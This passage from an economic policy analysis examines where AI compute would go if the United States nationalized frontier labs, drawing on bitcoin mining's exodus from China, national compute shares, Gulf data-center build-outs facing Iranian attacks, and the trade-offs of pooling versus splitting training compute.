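Export license requirements could keep some chips from reaching the buyers who wanted them. According to Holland & Knight, they cover direct exports from the United States, resale from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A French company that bought chips without a license would still need one to resell them to a Saudi data center. If Washington refused, the chips would have to stay in France or go to another permitted buyer. They would still count toward the world total, but they might be in a place with less electricity or fewer customers.

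### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining shows how quickly computing power can leave a country. Miners earn new coins by running specialized machines that compete to add transactions to bitcoin's public record. In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The government called for a crackdown in May, and provinces began closing mines within weeks.

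The network's total computing power fell by about half between the middle of May and early July. It returned to its May level in December, about seven months after the crackdown began. Cambridge's estimates show the US share rising from 17% in April to 35% in August, Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%, and Russia's from 7% to 11%. Because the total had shrunk, these increases exaggerate how many machines had arrived in each country. The estimates also rely on miners' internet addresses, which miners can disguise. China's share appeared to fall to zero in July, then returned to about a fifth that autumn, so some miners had probably never left.

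Some of the recovery came from new machines that American mining companies had ordered before the ban, rather than from Chinese miners' machines. The price of bitcoin also roughly doubled between July and November, which made mining more attractive everywhere. The network pays out about the same number of coins however many machines take part, so when Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more for the same work and had an immediate reason to expand.

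A similar recovery would be much less reassuring in AI. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's AI compute doubles about every seven months. If it fell and took seven months to return to its old level, it would then be half what it would have been without the interruption.

Mining machines were also far easier to move. A typical one weighed about 15 kilograms and worked on its own, with a fan for cooling and an ordinary internet connection. Owners could pack thousands of them into shipping containers and plug them in wherever they found cheap electricity, even in a shed. If a machine went offline for an hour, its owner lost only an hour's income.

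A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips weighs more than a ton, uses as much power as dozens of cryptocurrency mining machines, and needs liquid cooling. To train a large model, thousands of these chips must exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Before moving them, the owner would have to build another data center with the right power supply, cooling and network, and might need an export license.

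China also had no use for the mining machines and mostly let their owners take them away, but a US government that nationalized a lab would want to keep the lab's chips. Investors could take only their money, so other countries would have to buy new chips.

Even the miners had trouble finding suitable places. Kazakhstan took in so many that it ran short of electricity within months. The grid operator rationed their power, then cut them off completely for a time in January 2022. Some miners then had to move again.

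### National shares of AI compute

Most countries that might attract redirected money are starting with very little compute. Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, though they consider the national shares broadly representative. Epoch AI reported the same US and Chinese shares that May.

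More recent figures use different measures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's data on chip owners, estimates that China now owns about 11% of the world's AI compute, measured by power capacity. It assumes that by 2031 China will have 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which would leave about 69% for the United States. Poleg, also using Epoch's data, finds that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models up to August 2026. A chip in Norway can belong to an American company and train a model for a British one, so a figure for one measure doesn't update a figure for another.

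Even a large loss of American compute would change these shares only modestly. If the United States lost a tenth of its 2025 compute, or 7.5 points of the world total, other countries would add about 2.2 points at a diversion ratio of 0.29. If none of that went to China, countries outside the United States and China would have 22% more compute than before. The world total would be 5% smaller, and the American share would fall from 75% to 71%. To replace the whole loss, countries outside the United States and China would have to increase their compute by 75%.

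### What the Gulf has built

The Gulf states are more likely than most countries to achieve such growth quickly, because they have money, energy and permission to buy at least some American chips. Most of what they have announced has not been built yet. A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that phase as almost finished. But The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion column from late October, said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. Gulf News still described the site as under construction in November.

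Two hundred megawatts is less than Colossus needed in March 2025, when it was the world's leading AI supercomputer. It is also less than half of the 457 megawatts that OpenAI has agreed to rent from TensorWave alone. Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE* that in October 2025 G42 had no confirmed completion dates for the other 800 megawatts or the rest of the campus.

Electricity is probably the easiest part of the Emirati project to buy. At full load, 1 gigawatt of data centers would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers do today, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. The National reports that a $6.1 billion solar and battery plant, due in 2027, should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, and that a gas plant of the same size, intended for data centers, has $980 million in financing. The gas plant thus costs about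 3% as much as the $30 billion cluster it could supply. State-backed companies also plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together, so an Emirati developer may avoid the years of waiting for power that are common in the United States.

War is a more serious problem. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April the Iranian armed forces identified Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reported that by September Emirati officials were considering spreading the later phases across the country, adding air defenses and putting some buildings underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

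These changes would make the compute more expensive and possibly less useful. Each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and training runs work best when the chips are close together. The estimated cost of Stargate UAE had already risen from about $20 billion to more than $30 billion before the war (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). So the 20% foreign cost premium in the worked example may be too low for a heavily protected site in the Gulf, even if it is too high for one in a safer country.

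If the United States nationalized OpenAI, the Stargate UAE data center would remain with G42, an Emirati company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. But OpenAI is a main partner in the project, and once nationalized it might prefer to do its computing in the United States. G42 would then need another customer and, if its own approval to receive chips lapsed in April 2027, another way to get them. Oracle is on the US government's list of approved chip recipients and could still import them.

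Saudi Arabia is further behind on large sites, though some smaller systems are running. Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, has begun offering services on Nvidia and AMD chips to government and business customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Its largest project is at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported on 1 September that construction had started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts. The infrastructure company DataVolt will own and operate the site.

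Humain has also agreed to expand its use of Nvidia chips by up to 84 megawatts. The first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 chips, were due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, and the other 70 from the middle of 2027. The expansion is small compared with Humain's target of 1.7 gigawatts in 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain wants to sign up customers before it builds. The cloud company Nebius has preliminarily agreed to take half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, starting in late 2027. Humain is also planning a $2.5 billion data center fund so that it can rely less on its shareholders' money.

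Investors displaced by a takeover could therefore invest in Saudi Arabia, but they would face some of the same risks there as in the UAE. Humain still needs American approval for its chips, and in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned of attacks on data centers across the region if the conflict resumed, according to The National. Neither country could easily turn to Chinese chips if Washington withheld American ones. G42 promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

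Some Gulf compute would still serve American companies. Humain has reserved 50 megawatts of its new Nvidia chips for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Investors could finance that capacity without helping any Saudi lab train a model.

### One large lab or many small ones

Even if world compute stayed the same, the largest training runs could become much smaller. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic would each have received 15 of the 30 units in the worked example. If the state bought nothing and redirected money paid for all 30 units elsewhere, the diversion ratio would be 1. If ten foreign labs split those units equally, each would get 3. For a lab that used the same fraction of its new compute on its biggest model, the training run would be a fifth as large.

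The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. A training run a fifth as large would therefore be at least a year behind the trend. If supercomputers keep growing as they have, the leading one in 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, while Mistral's target for that year is 1 gigawatt.

Foreign labs could reduce this disadvantage by merging or by training a model across several linked data centers. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to use linked sites more often as power becomes scarce. But ten rival labs in different countries would have little reason to share their chips, and their governments might object. Better methods could help more, as Moonshot showed when it came close to GPT-5's performance with far less training compute.

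Splitting compute among many countries also matters less for running models than for training them. Ten smaller data centers can serve customers about as well as one large one, if each can run the model. A takeover that scattered compute this way might therefore leave customers with plenty of AI services while slowing the development of new frontier models.

A state project could have the opposite effect by pooling compute that private labs would have kept apart. If the state funded 21.25 of the 30 units and put them into one project, that project would get 42% more new compute than either lab would have received alone. It would also take over both labs' existing capacity. If the labs were equally large, combining everything could double the biggest training run. At the recent rate of growth, a doubling takes about five or six months.

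A government could easily lose those months through delays. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that combining Western compute would speed up a single project, but that bureaucracy and reduced innovation might cancel the gain. China might also speed up its own work in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought considers the net effect unclear. The gain from pooling would come only once, while a state that bought chips more slowly than private investors would fall further behind them every year.

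Pooling would also be difficult in practice. Anthropic trains on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and OpenAI is adding hundreds of megawatts of AMD chips. Software written for one kind of chip often needs a lot of work to run well on another. The chips are also spread across many sites owned by different companies. The state might find it easier to give each cluster a separate job, such as training the main model or running experiments.

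A stronger argument for pooling is that frontier training may become too expensive for private labs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that training a leading model in 2030 could require a 5-gigawatt data center and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any start-up could raise. OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 makes that limit on fundraising less certain, at least for the leading American labs, but it remains plausible for Mistral and every other foreign lab.

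Belfield proposed a US-led partnership between governments and companies, open to American allies, rather than an American takeover. Allies would join partly to get access to advanced chips. If France or Japan funded this project with money that would otherwise have gone to a domestic lab, the diversion ratio would fall, but the largest training run could grow.
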